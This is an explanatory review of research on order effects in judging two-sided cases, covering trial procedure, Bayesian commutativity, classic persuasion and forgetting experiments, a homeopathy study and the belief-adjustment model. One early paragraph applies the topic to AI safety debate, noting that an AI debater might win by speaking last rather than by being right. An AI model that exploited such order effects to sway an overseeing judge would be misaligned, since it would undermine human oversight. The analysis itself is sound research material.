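# Order effects in judging two-sided cases: how large they are and whether they replicate

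## What an order effect is and how its size is measured

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which a person meets the same material. The question comes up whenever someone must choose between two opposing cases, because one side usually has to go first. Psychologists have run experiments on it for decades, but lawmakers have had to set rules without waiting for the results. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes how the United States and Germany chose opposite rules for the end of a criminal trial. American federal procedure lets the prosecution close, the defence reply and the prosecution rebut, so the government speaks last. German law guarantees the defendant the last word.

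Order effects also matter for a proposal in AI safety in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not settle the matter alone. If the systems are nearly equal in skill, a few points gained by speaking last might outweigh the advantage of being right. Whether this is a real worry depends on the size of order effects, which studies report in several different units.

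### One case in two orders

Suppose a gardener is on trial for setting fire to a rival's van. The prosecution has a neighbour who picked him out and a receipt for a can of petrol. The defence has a phone record that places his phone across town. Two hundred people read the whole file, randomly assigned to start with either the prosecution's case or the defence's. Each person then estimates the probability that the gardener is guilty. The average is 50% among those who read the prosecution's case first and 60% among those who read the defence's case first.

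The prosecution did ten points better when it came last. That difference is the order gap: how well a side does when the judge hears it last, minus how well it does when the judge hears it first. A positive gap means recency, an advantage for the side heard last, and a negative gap means primacy, an advantage for the side heard first. The gap is the same whichever side is measured. The defence got an average probability of innocence of 50% when it came last and 40% when it came first, also a gap of ten points.

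The gap does not show which group is nearer the truth, since the file might deserve 55% or 70%. Some experimenters add a third group that reads the two sides' evidence in alternation. This is called interleaved order, as opposed to block order, where all of one side's material comes before all of the other's. The third group gives a reference point between the two extremes, but its reading is not neutral, because interleaved evidence also has an order.

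Gaps in real experiments can be much smaller than the one in the invented example. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by McKenzie and colleagues in which people imagined themselves as jurors and read a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. Their average confidence in guilt was 0.72 when the prosecution came first and 0.75 when it came last, a recency effect of 0.03.

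### Why order should not matter to an ideal reasoner

The usual standard for judging evidence well is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for calculating how much new evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent.

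Suppose the gardener starts at even odds of guilt, the neighbour's identification is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the phone record is a third as likely. A judge who hears the prosecution first moves from odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 80%, and then to 4/3, or 57%. A judge who hears the defence first moves from 1 to 1/3, or 25%, and then to 4/3. The two judges are 55 percentage points apart after hearing one side, but they reach the same probability after hearing both.

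The final probability of guilt is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first, even if the two pieces are not independent. It depends on how likely they are *together* under guilt and under innocence, and "E1 and E2" is the same event as "E2 and E1", so P(guilt | E1, E2) = P(guilt | E2, E1). In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly calls the general idea the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. It says that, so far as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which the evidence arrived makes no difference. His example is a person who consults two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. If this person treats any settled opinion as a reason to dismiss whatever comes later, his final belief depends on which authority he happened to visit first, perhaps only because that office was closer to his home.

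The opposite error is just as easy to construct. *The commutativity of evidence*, a philosophical article on how to respond when equally competent people disagree, considers a reasoner who moves part of the way towards each speaker in turn. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, the prosecutor argues for 90%, the defence lawyer argues for 10%, and the judge always moves halfway. If the prosecutor speaks first, the judge moves to 70% and then to 40%. If the prosecutor speaks last, the judge moves to 30% and then to 60%. The order gap is 20 points towards recency, and it results entirely from moving halfway each time, since the judge forgot nothing and favoured neither side. In this example the gap equals 80 points times the square of the fraction moved, so a judge who moves only a tenth of the way each time shows a gap of less than one point.

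The most important proviso is that later evidence may legitimately answer earlier evidence, so the effect of a single piece of evidence can depend on order even though the final judgment should not. A petrol receipt, taken alone, might be six times as likely if the gardener is guilty as if he is innocent. The defence then shows that he buys a can every week for his mowers. That habit has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a judge who has not yet heard about the receipt, but 0.2 for one who has, because it removes most of the receipt's force. This looks like recency if one measures only the change at that step. But a judge who learns about the mowers first will give the receipt a ratio of only 1.2, so the combined ratio is the same in both orders (6 × 0.2 = 1 × 1.2).

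Rebuttal also makes this principle harder to satisfy, because a lawyer who speaks second can reply to what the other side said, while one who speaks first can only guess what the other side will say. If the speeches change when the order changes, the judge no longer receives the same material, and any difference in the verdict combines the effect of order with the effect of having a chance to reply. Experiments avoid this by fixing the texts in advance, but live trials and debates do not.

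Order can also be part of the evidence. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, examined hearsay, where one witness reports what another one said. Swapping a reliable and an unreliable witness within such a chain changes what the testimony is worth under Bayes' rule, but 49.18% of their lay participants wrongly concluded that it made no difference. This order is a fact about how the testimony was passed along, and a judge who hears the whole chain described can take it into account whenever the description arrives. Wojciechowski and colleagues consider a more general way to reconcile order effects with Bayes' rule, which is to include the order of presentation in what the reasoner knows. They reject it as after-the-fact repair because it doesn't predict when to expect primacy, recency or neither. In an experiment that assigns orders at random, the order also carries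 no information about guilt.

People look more closely at evidence that goes against what they already believe, and sometimes they find a real flaw, or a rival explanation that others missed. Someone who hears the prosecution first may therefore examine the phone record harder and notice, correctly, that the gardener could have left his phone at home. Kelly argues that this person's resulting belief can be reasonable, because the flaw is a reason however the person came to look for it. So a primacy effect in a group does not prove that any one member reasoned badly from what he or she had noticed. It is still an order effect, and it puts the defendant at a disadvantage, because the alibi gets extra scrutiny only for having come second.

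### From ratings to probabilities to verdicts

Depending on the study, participants give a rating (for example, from 1 for "definitely innocent" to 10 for "definitely guilty"), a probability of guilt, or a verdict. The same numerical difference on two of these measures does not represent the same size of effect.

Ratings can be converted linearly to a 0-to-1 scale. Wojciechowski and colleagues converted their 1-to-10 ratings by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so one step on the original scale became about 0.11, or 11 points. They describe the conversion as purely stylistic. A rating of 8 becomes 0.78, which looks like a probability, but the judge who circled 8 did not estimate a 78% chance of guilt.

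A standardised difference, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups, which measures how widely judges in the same group differ from each other. Stretching the rating scale multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so d does not change. In the same study, ratings given after only the first half of a case had standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a d of 0.25 would correspond to a difference of about 0.06, or roughly half a step on the original rating.

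Calculating d from verdicts requires one more assumption, that judges' impressions of the case are normally distributed on a continuous scale and each judge votes for a side when their impression passes some threshold. If a side wins 55% of verdicts when it speaks last and 45% when it speaks first, the order gap is 10 points. Under this assumption, the average impression is 0.126 standard deviations above the threshold when the side speaks last and 0.126 below it when the side speaks first, so d = 0.25. A common shortcut, which divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81, gives 0.22. With either value, the two groups' impressions overlap heavily. A randomly chosen judge who heard the side last will have a more favourable impression of it than a randomly chosen judge who heard it first about 57% of the time.

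The second experiment of Engel and colleagues is a useful test of these conversions because the same mock jurors gave both a probability of guilt and a verdict on a theft. Among those who had not stated a provisional opinion along the way, the study's regressions imply an average probability of guilt of 54% with the incriminating evidence first and 69% with it last, and conviction rates of about 28% and 55%. These gaps of 15 and 27 points are close in standardised terms. The probability gap is about 0.6, if the spread between jurors is the 25 points or so that the standard errors suggest, and the verdict gap is 0.6 to 0.7. The two measures agree less closely among participants who had stated a provisional opinion, with fitted gaps of 11 points for probabilities and 25 for verdicts, or roughly 0.4 and 0.6 in standardised terms.

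The value of d depends on the spread of the judgments as well as the size of the shift, so the same five-point shift yields a larger d when judges mostly agree than when they disagree. It is therefore not the true size from which the other measures follow. Wojciechowski and colleagues chose not to report standardised effects, arguing that their data vary in several ways at once and there is no single spread to divide by.

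### The same shift in belief, different verdicts

Because of the threshold, an order effect can be clear in people's beliefs but not show up in their decisions. Suppose that judges convict when they think guilt is at least 75% likely, that their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the prosecution's speaking last always raises their estimate by exactly 5 points.

| Prosecution's case | Average belief in guilt, prosecution first / last | Share who convict, prosecution first / last | Verdict gap |
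|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45% / 50% | 0.1% / 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| Middling | 60% / 65% | 7% / 16% | 9 points |
| Close to the threshold | 72.5% / 77.5% | 40% / 60% | 20 points |

The shift is half a standard deviation in every row. In the weak case, almost no judges are within five points of the 75% threshold, so the verdicts barely change. In the close case, a large share of judges are within five points of that threshold, so the same shift changes many more verdicts. When verdicts split about evenly, the gap between the two orders is about 40 times d in percentage points, and it shrinks as the case becomes more one-sided. An experimenter who uses a one-sided case can therefore correctly report that order did not change the verdict, but that result does not show what order would do in a close case.

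A difference in verdicts that is not statistically significant is not necessarily zero. The first experiment by Engel and colleagues compared presenting the incriminating evidence first with interleaving the evidence. Order changed the estimated probability of guilt (p = .0105) but had no significant effect on verdicts (p = .2131). The regression coefficients nevertheless imply conviction rates of about 27% in one order and 37% in the other among participants who gave no provisional opinion. Verdicts are a less sensitive measure than probabilities because they don't show how close a juror was to deciding the other way, and with 221 participants a ten-point difference could easily have been chance.

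### The average and the individual judge

All of these figures describe groups. Suppose half the judges lean by ten points towards whichever side they hear first, and the other half lean by ten points towards whichever side they hear last. The average order gap is then zero, even though order changes every judge's opinion.

A nonzero gap is hardly more informative about individual judges. If a side wins 55% when it goes last and 45% when it goes first, at least 10% of judges would have voted differently under the other order. But the figures are also consistent with every judge switching, with 55% voting for the side only when it goes last and 45% only when it goes first.

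There is some evidence that judges differ in this way. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990), in *Juror interpretations of ambiguous evidence*, showed participants an ambiguous piece of evidence with a lawyer's explanation either before or after it. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, people high in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were swayed more by an explanation that came before the evidence, and people low in it by one that came after. An experiment that pooled the two groups could have found very little order effect. *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* models order effects with the probability rules of quantum mechanics, which let the order of questions matter, and with classical rules, which do not. It reports that people differed in how they represented a problem, and that these differences were related to their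 scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong.

An individual's order gap is hard to observe directly because nobody can hear the same case for the first time twice. Experimenters can give one person many different cases in mixed orders, but then the merits of the cases vary along with the order, and it takes a lot of cases to separate the two. Most studies instead measure the group average, which predicts reasonably well how a large pool of judges will vote but is a much weaker guide to how a single judge will decide a case.

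## Persuasion experiments with two opposing messages, and the effect of delay

In the first experiments on order, students in classrooms read or heard an argument for one side of a public question, then an argument for the other side, and marked their opinion on a scale. Later researchers kept this design but added a week's delay, either between the two arguments or between the second argument and the judgment. These delays matter outside the laboratory because some judges decide as soon as the last speaker finishes and others take days.

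### The law of primacy and the first results against it

Frederick Lund (1925), in *The Law of Primacy in Persuasion*, gave college students a text on one side of a controversial issue and then one on the other. The text they read first influenced them more, whichever position it defended. Lund inferred a general law that the side presented first persuades more. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, a review of early persuasion research, mentions that an instructor presented both sides in Lund's experiment, a detail that later looked important.

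The law stood for about 25 years, until a 1950 study by Harvey Cromwell found the opposite, that later arguments changed attitudes more than earlier ones. In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley reviewed the evidence and concluded that neither primacy nor recency appeared consistently. They suggested looking for the conditions that produce each, and gave the teacher who addresses his own class as an example of a special condition.

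Hovland and Mandell then tried to repeat Lund's result, in a study in the 1957 volume *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Half of their participants got the arguments in favour first and the other half got the arguments against first. Everyone filled in an opinion questionnaire after each side. According to Cohen's summary, some groups showed primacy but most showed recency. Hovland and Mandell guessed that Lund's students had been more motivated to learn the first text, and that stating an opinion after it had committed them to that opinion.

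Hovland and his colleagues tested the idea about commitment separately. They presented one side of an issue without telling participants that another would follow, then asked half of them to write down their opinions for publication and half to do so anonymously. Everyone then received the other side. Participants who had written for publication changed their opinions less in response to the second side, which the experimenters counted as a primacy effect. Writing anonymously didn't reduce the second side's influence, and Hovland and Mandell's questionnaires had also been anonymous. If this is right, a juror gives an advantage to the side that spoke first by announcing a view before hearing the other side, but not by keeping a private tally.

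Luchins ran a related series of experiments, also in Cohen's review, with two blocks of information about a stranger, one describing an introvert and the other an extrovert. Participants mostly formed their impression from the block they read first. To weaken this effect, Luchins warned one group beforehand that first impressions can mislead, gave a second group the same warning between the blocks, and gave a third group arithmetic problems between the blocks. All three groups showed recency, which was strongest with the early warning and weakest with the arithmetic.

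A short interruption was enough to turn primacy into recency, but a warning was more effective. This counts against the idea that a gap works by letting people forget the first block, because participants who were warned early had no gap. A simpler explanation is that the second block has more influence when something makes people weigh it separately. Luchins's material also differs from a debate in that a single source contradicted itself, and readers may have explained away the second block as an exception to the first.

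### Miller and Campbell's forgetting curves

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, tried to explain both primacy and recency with one model. In this model, a message loses influence the way people forget memorised material, quickly at first and then more slowly. Once two opposing messages have both begun to fade, the listener's opinion is the difference between what remains of each.

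An invented curve shows what follows from this. Suppose that a message has an influence of 100 when it ends and 100/(1 + 1.5t) after t weeks. Its influence falls to 40 after one week and 25 after two, a loss of 60 points in the first week and only 15 in the second. If a listener hears the plaintiff's case, waits a week, hears the defence's case and decides immediately, the defence leads by 60 points (100 to 40). If the listener waits another week before deciding, the lead shrinks to 15 (40 to 25). Reversing the order of the cases puts the plaintiff ahead by the same amount, so the order gap on this scale is twice the lead.

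Miller and Campbell tested four timings, using intervals of a week. Their material came from a real trial in which the plaintiff sought damages for a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the court transcripts to put all the material supporting the plaintiff in one block and all the material supporting the defence in another, then played participants a recording of both.

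| Timing | Influence left, first / second message (invented curve) | Lead of the second message | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to back, judged at once | 99 / 100 | 1 | No clear order effect |
| Back to back, judged a week later | 40 / 40 | 0 | Primacy |
| A week apart, judged at once | 40 / 100 | 60 | Recency |
| A week apart, judged a week later | 25 / 40 | 15 | No clear order effect |

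The third row matches the model's main prediction, that recency should be strongest when a long gap separates the messages and the judgment immediately follows the second. This is because the first message has already passed the steep part of its forgetting curve, while the second is still at the top.

The second row is harder to explain with the model. The last message has always had less time to fade, so forgetting alone can produce recency or no order effect, but never primacy. To produce primacy, the model needs some further advantage for the first message. Smith's encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes one such advantage, in which the first message interferes with how people process a second one that follows immediately.

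Suppose this interference gives the first message a lasting 10-point advantage when the two are back to back. On the invented curve, the first message would then lead by about 9 points in the first row and 10 in the second, but Miller and Campbell found primacy only in the second. A curve that drops much more steeply in the first hour would fit their result. The first message could then lose 10 points while the second was playing, which would cancel its advantage when people judged immediately. A week later both messages would be on the flat part of the curve, where an hour's difference in age hardly matters, so the first message would lead by about 10 points.

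The model fits all four rows, but it needs two adjustable quantities to do so, the size of the first message's advantage and the steepness of the early drop. It is more useful for its qualitative claims, which other researchers could test. A gap between the messages should increase recency, and a wait before the judgment should reduce it.

### Two tests of the model

Chester Insko (1964) varied the timing of arguments and measurements again, in *Primacy versus Recency in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Arguments and Measures*. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, reviews this study together with Miller and Campbell's and one by Watts and McGuire. In general, participants remembered less of a message and agreed with it less the longer ago they had heard it. The model can explain order effects by forgetting only if this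 is true.

The most direct test is Wilson and Miller's (1968) *Repetition, Order of Presentation, and Timing of Arguments and Measures as Determinants of Opinion Change*, which used Miller and Campbell's trial recording and one-week intervals with 320 students. Students who judged immediately after the second side showed clear recency, but it had almost vanished among those who judged a week later. The model's most distinctive prediction was that putting a week between the two sides would increase recency, and it did not.

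Wilson and Miller's figures make it possible to estimate the size of these effects, though the calculation that follows is arithmetic on their table and not a result that they reported. For each of the four timings, the table gives a net order effect summed over four pairs of groups. The sums are 17 and 16 for the two timings with immediate judgment, and 0 and 2 for the two with judgment a week later. Dividing by four gives average differences of 4.25, 4, 0 and 0.5 points on the opinion scale. The error mean square, which is the average squared spread of opinions within groups, is 16, so the standard deviation is 4. Dividing again gives:

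- d = 1.1 and 1.0 when students judged at once
- d = 0 and 0.1 when they judged a week later

A d of 1 is very large. In a case where verdicts split about evenly, a side would win roughly 69% of the time when it went last and 31% when it went first, a gap of about 38 percentage points. The verdict gap among Engel and colleagues' mock jurors was smaller.

These estimates aren't precise. If Wilson and Miller spread their 320 students evenly over the four timings and two orders, each d compares 40 students with 40 others and has a margin of about ±0.45. The recency effect at immediate judgment is well outside that margin. For judgments after a week, combining the two timings gives a d of about 0.06 with a margin of ±0.3. That rules out an effect close to the immediate one, but not a d of 0.35, which would still shift a close case by around 14 points. The comparison between gap and no gap is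 the least certain because it is a difference between two differences. Its margin is about ±0.65, so the experiment could have missed a moderate boost from a gap.

The recency that appeared without any gap between the messages is a bigger problem for Miller and Campbell than the missing boost. With the same recording and timing, they had found no clear order effect. They had also found primacy when the two sides were presented back to back and judged a week later, but Wilson and Miller's sums for delayed judgments show no primacy in that condition.

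Forgetting curves can still fit Wilson and Miller's numbers if nearly all the fading happens while the second message is still playing and the curve is flat afterwards. The first message is then just as weak after an hour as after a week, so a gap between the messages doesn't increase the second message's advantage. A week after the second message, both are equally weak, so order makes no difference. But this model no longer describes forgetting over days, and amounts to a claim that a new message displaces the old one almost at once and then fades within a week.

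Immediate recency can also arise without forgetting. A judge who moves part of the way towards each speaker in turn will favour the last one, however long the gap between the speeches. But he should still favour the last speaker a week later, unless his opinion drifts back towards where it started. Greenwald's summary suggests that such drift is common, since agreement with a message declines with time.

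If the recency effect in Wilson and Miller's students disappeared because they had forgotten most of what both sides told them, then waiting a week made their judgments fairer only by making them less informed. A judge who used delay as a remedy could avoid this problem by rereading a transcript, but the order in which he reread the two sides might then matter too.

### Memory explains little of the opinion

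If the last speaker has an advantage because people remember that speaker's arguments better, people who remember more of one side should favour that side. Wilson and Miller found a correlation of only .28 between memory and opinion, so differences in memory account for about 8% (.28 squared) of the variation in opinion.

By a rough calculation, memory falls far short of explaining recency. If memory influences opinion only as strongly as the correlation indicates, a shift of one standard deviation in what people remember moves opinion by 0.28 standard deviations. The order of the two sides moved opinion by a full standard deviation. To do that through memory alone, it would have to shift memory by about 3.6 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. Memory tests are noisy, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is, but even if the true correlation were twice as high, the required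 shift would be 1.8 standard deviations. Opinion could also influence memory, since people may recall the arguments they already agree with.

Because cause can't be inferred from a correlation alone, Greenwald and his assistants Rosita Albert and Dallas Cullen changed what people remembered to see whether their opinions changed too. They wrote six brief arguments for American foreign aid and six against it. Some participants received only the six on one side and rehearsed them for a memory test. Others read all twelve, then rehearsed only the six that the experimenters had underlined, all for aid in one group and all against it in another. A further group rehearsed all twelve.

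Rehearsal had a large effect on memory. On the immediate test, participants who had read all twelve arguments but rehearsed only six recalled an average of 3.0 of those six and 0.3 of the rest. On an unexpected test a week later, they recalled 1.8 and 0.3. Yet opinions about foreign aid did not differ among the three groups that had read both sides, either on the immediate test or a week later. Opinions did differ between the groups that had read only one side, by about one standard deviation on the immediate test and 0.9 a week later, as estimated from the test statistics Greenwald reports.

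Participants who read both sides and rehearsed one remembered about as lopsided a case as those who never saw the other side. Only those who had read both sides knew that the other side had credible arguments, even if they could no longer recall them. Each group that read both sides had only 18 or 19 people, so a modest effect of memory could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as the effect of reading only one side.

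Greenwald's explanation is that people are persuaded more by what they think in response to a message than by the message itself. In another experiment, he and Albert had about 90 students on each side make up five arguments for either specialised or general undergraduate education, then study another student's arguments for the opposite side. Students remembered far more of their own arguments than of the other student's, with a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations going by the reported statistics. Their opinions also leaned towards the side they had argued for, but the difference was again much smaller, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of this difference may have come from students liking their own ideas, which they rated as more original.

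Johnson's (1970) master's thesis, *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*, found an even weaker link between recall and opinion. Students read arguments for and against their university's pass-fail grading system and gave their opinions either immediately or after a week. Their final opinion correlated .09 with how much they recalled and .46 with how far they accepted the arguments, though accepting an argument is nearly the same as holding the opinion it supports.

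Johnson also found no recency in immediate judgments, which contradicts Wilson and Miller, and no primacy after a week, which agrees with them. The materials may explain the disagreement. Johnson's students read short statements about a grading system that applied to them and rated their attitudes towards it beforehand, while Wilson and Miller's students listened to a trial about strangers and a vaporizer. Johnson's students may already have had settled views, which would give them less reason to follow the last statement they read.

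### Familiarity, relevance and effort

Several researchers tried to use that idea to predict who shows primacy and who shows recency. In *Familiarity and the Order of Presentation of Persuasive Communications* (1961), Robert Lana chose a topic his participants knew little about. He gave one group a long introductory talk, another a short one, and a third none. Twelve days later, half of each group heard the arguments for and then the arguments against, and the other half heard them in the opposite order. Familiarity made primacy more likely, and the group without an introduction showed recency.

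One later theory predicted nearly the reverse. Schultz (1963) proposed that people respond most to novelty, so the first message should have the advantage on an unfamiliar topic, and familiar topics should show a small primacy effect or none. Lana's 1963 follow-up varied controversy instead of familiarity. College students showed primacy on a controversial topic and no order effect on an uncontroversial one, but high school students showed no order effect on either. Familiarity, controversy and age might therefore all matter, but the evidence for each comes from only one or two comparisons.

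By the mid-1960s the number of such variables had become a problem. Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966), in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, proposed putting them in a single system, assuming that some variables are better than others at producing primacy or recency. A ranking like this would be useful if researchers could fix it in advance. If they adjust it after each new result, it can fit any outcome and so doesn't help predict how a new judge will respond to a new case.

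Personal relevance has had more influence on later work. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, argued that the order effect depends on how hard people think about the first message. According to Smith's summary of findings by Wegener and his colleagues, people who are motivated and able to think about the material tend to show primacy, while others tend to show recency. The proposed reason is that people with a stake in the question work through the first message and form a firm opinion, which they use to resist the second, while people with no stake form a weak opinion that the second message easily replaces. This fits Kassin and colleagues' finding that mock jurors who enjoy effortful thinking leaned towards the explanation they heard first.

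Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), an experiment often cited in support, is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants received a message and then a counter-message, and those who enjoy thinking kept their first opinion while the others changed their minds. But the counter-message was deliberately weaker than the original. A good judge should keep a well-supported opinion against a weak objection, so without a group that received the weak message first, the experiment can't separate an order effect from good judgment.

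Petty, Tormala, Hawkins and Wegener (2001) also found that the rule depends on how the arguments are presented. When arguments for and against an exam policy came in distinct chunks, people who enjoy thinking showed primacy and the others showed recency, consistent with the rule. When the same arguments were unchunked, both groups showed the opposite effect. The sides in a trial or debate are usually easy to tell apart, so the chunked version is probably the better guide to those settings.

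The findings on effort are also in some tension. In research on first impressions, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people who feel personally responsible for a decision, or think its outcome is important, show smaller primacy and recency effects. Smith presents this as consistent with the persuasion findings, but the practical implications differ. If Tetlock is right, making judges more careful reduces the problem, whereas if Wegener and his colleagues are right, it turns recency into primacy, and a careful judge may be as far off as a careless one. Both could be right if conscientious judges put their effort into the whole case and interested ones put it mainly into the first half, but neither result establishes that.

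### A recent test with science messages

Liekefett and Becker ran the newest large experiments on this question. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages on the Non-Effectiveness of Homeopathy* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people in Germany who already believed in homeopathy. Participants read two short texts in one order or the other. One described individual studies that had found evidence for homeopathy, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. After each text, participants rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. At the end, they said whether they still believed that homeopathy works beyond the placebo effect, no longer believed it, or didn't know.

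In the first experiment, with 286 participants, the share who said they no longer believed was 16 percentage points higher when the text on the scientific consensus came last than when it came first. In the second, with 322 participants, the gap was 15 points, although the share who still believed did not differ significantly between the two orders. In the third, a replication with 516 participants and a preregistered hypothesis, the gap was 18 points. All three gaps are recency effects. They would correspond to a d of around 0.4 if verdicts split about evenly, and somewhat more if they didn't.

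The third experiment also included groups who read the same two texts without rating the research in between. For them the gap was 3 points in the other direction, not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gaps, about 20 points, was statistically significant (p = .012), though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. Based on the standard error they report for the comparison, the margin on the 3-point gap should be about ±11 points. So without the rating in between, the data are compatible with anything from a recency effect of 8 points to a primacy effect of 14.

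Liekefett and Becker explain the effect by people's wish to be consistent. Believers who first read about favourable studies rated the research as more trustworthy than those who first read the consensus text (5.35 against 4.81 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). When the same field of research then contradicted them, they found it harder to dismiss. Those who began with the consensus text could call the research untrustworthy straight away and keep their belief. A graphical check of the data fits this explanation, as the believers who changed their minds mostly kept their trust rating steady, while those who didn't lowered it.

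The earlier experiment on public commitment found primacy when participants made a statement between the messages, whereas this one found recency. Hovland's participants had taken a position on the issue itself, so consistency favored the first side. Liekefett and Becker's participants had vouched for the source of the evidence, so consistency favored accepting the unfavorable evidence that the same source presented next. Consistency isn't the only possible explanation, though. A question in the middle also encourages people to judge step by step, and Liekefett and Becker point out that a well-known theory of belief updating predicts recency in that case.

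Other recent studies of two-sided messages have produced conflicting evidence on whether the question in the middle is necessary. Wang and Huang (2024) found that, without such a question, a message about in-person classes during the pandemic changed more minds when a message affirming people's views came before it. Xu and Petty (2024) found that acknowledging the reader's own view works better at the end of a message than at the beginning, but they measured how open people said they were to the other side, not whether their beliefs changed. Their version with the acknowledgment first also began by announcing that it would explain why wearing face masks is important, which may have put readers on guard before they reached the acknowledgment.

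Without the question in the middle, the German participants were in much the same position as Wilson and Miller's students who heard both sides together and judged at once. Those students showed recency of about one standard deviation, but the German participants showed no detectable recency. The students had no opinion about the vaporizer before the recording began, whereas everyone in the German experiments already believed in homeopathy. The German texts were also shorter than a trial recording and easier to keep in mind together.

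## Belief-updating experiments, and the effect of how the judgment is asked for

In the German homeopathy experiments, order mattered only when people answered a question between the two texts. More than thirty years earlier, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had proposed a theory of this kind of difference in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their belief-adjustment model distinguishes step-by-step judgment, in which a person states an opinion after each piece of evidence, from end-of-sequence judgment, in which a person states one opinion after hearing everything. From this distinction and the length and complexity of the evidence, the model predicts whether a judge will show primacy, recency or neither.

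### How the belief-adjustment model works

The model represents a belief as a number from 0 to 1, such as a judge's probability that the defendant is guilty. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the judge as anchoring on the current belief and then adjusting it according to how strongly the new evidence confirms or disconfirms it. Hogarth and Einhorn wrote this as:

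Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before the k-th item of evidence and Sₖ is the belief after it. The strength of the item, as the judge sees it, is s(xₖ). R is the reference point against which the judge measures that strength, and wₖ is a weight.

The reference point depends on how the judge treats the evidence. In what Hogarth and Einhorn called evaluation, the judge asks whether each item counts for or against guilt, so the reference point is fixed at zero and strengths run from −1 to +1. In what they called estimation, the judge treats each item as an estimate of the answer, as when averaging a list of numbers, and compares it with the current belief, so R = Sₖ₋₁ and strengths run from 0 to 1. Evidence from two opposing sides usually fits evaluation better.

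The weight follows a contrast rule. When an item falls below the reference point, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁, so the belief drops in proportion to its current strength. When an item is above that point, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁), so the belief rises in proportion to its distance from 1. The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure the judge's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a strong belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information than a weak one does.

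Suppose a fully sensitive judge (α = β = 1) starts with a belief in guilt of 0.5 and hears a prosecution item of strength +0.5 and a defence item of strength −0.5. If the prosecution goes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the defence item then lowers it to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the defence goes first, the belief falls to 0.25, and the prosecution item then raises it to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The final beliefs differ by 25 points, a recency effect that favours the side heard last.

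In general, if the prosecution's item has strength p and the defence's has strength −n, the gap is α × β × p × n, whatever the starting belief. Two items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of 4 points. The model therefore predicts a large recency effect only when both sides present strong evidence.

The gap also depends on how the evidence is grouped. Suppose each side has four items of strength 0.2. If each side presents all its items together, they have a combined strength of 0.59 (1 − 0.8⁴), and the gap between starting with the prosecution and starting with the defence is 35 points. If the sides alternate one item at a time, the gap is only 9 points, about three quarters smaller, because neither side gets a long uninterrupted run at the end.

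The contrast rule resembles Bayes' rule in that the same evidence can move different beliefs by different amounts. An item of strength −0.5 takes a judge from 50% to 25%, as Bayes' rule would for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. At higher starting beliefs, the two rules give different results. After the same item, a judge who was 99% sure of guilt should fall only to 97% under Bayes' rule, but a fully sensitive judge in the model falls to about 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the two items in the worked example would cancel and leave the judge at 50% in either order.

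When all the evidence points the same way, the evaluation form of the model produces no order effect, because each positive item removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt and the result is the same in any order. The estimation form can produce one. If one expert puts the probability of guilt at 60% and another puts it at 90%, a fully sensitive judge who starts at 50% ends at 71% when the 90% estimate comes last and at 63% when it comes first. The second result is lower because a judge who has just heard 90% treats 60% as evidence against guilt, even though both experts think guilt is more likely than not.

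### What the model predicts

For conflicting evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on three features of the task.

| Evidence | One judgment at the end | A judgment after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

When people give one judgment at the end of a short, simple series, they anchor on an early impression and adjust once for what follows. If they adjust too little, the early evidence keeps too much influence. When the evidence is complex, it is hard to hold it all in mind until the end, so people update as they go without being asked, which produces a recency effect. In a long series, they become less sensitive to each new item as the evidence accumulates, which favours the early items.

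When people give a single final judgment, the model predicts opposite order effects for simple and complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, summarise the definitions. A task is simple if each piece of evidence is a single item and people can be expected to know the kind of task, and complex if there is a large amount of information or the material is unfamiliar. Many experiments could go in either category, so a researcher who classifies a task after seeing the result can make the model fit either primacy or recency.

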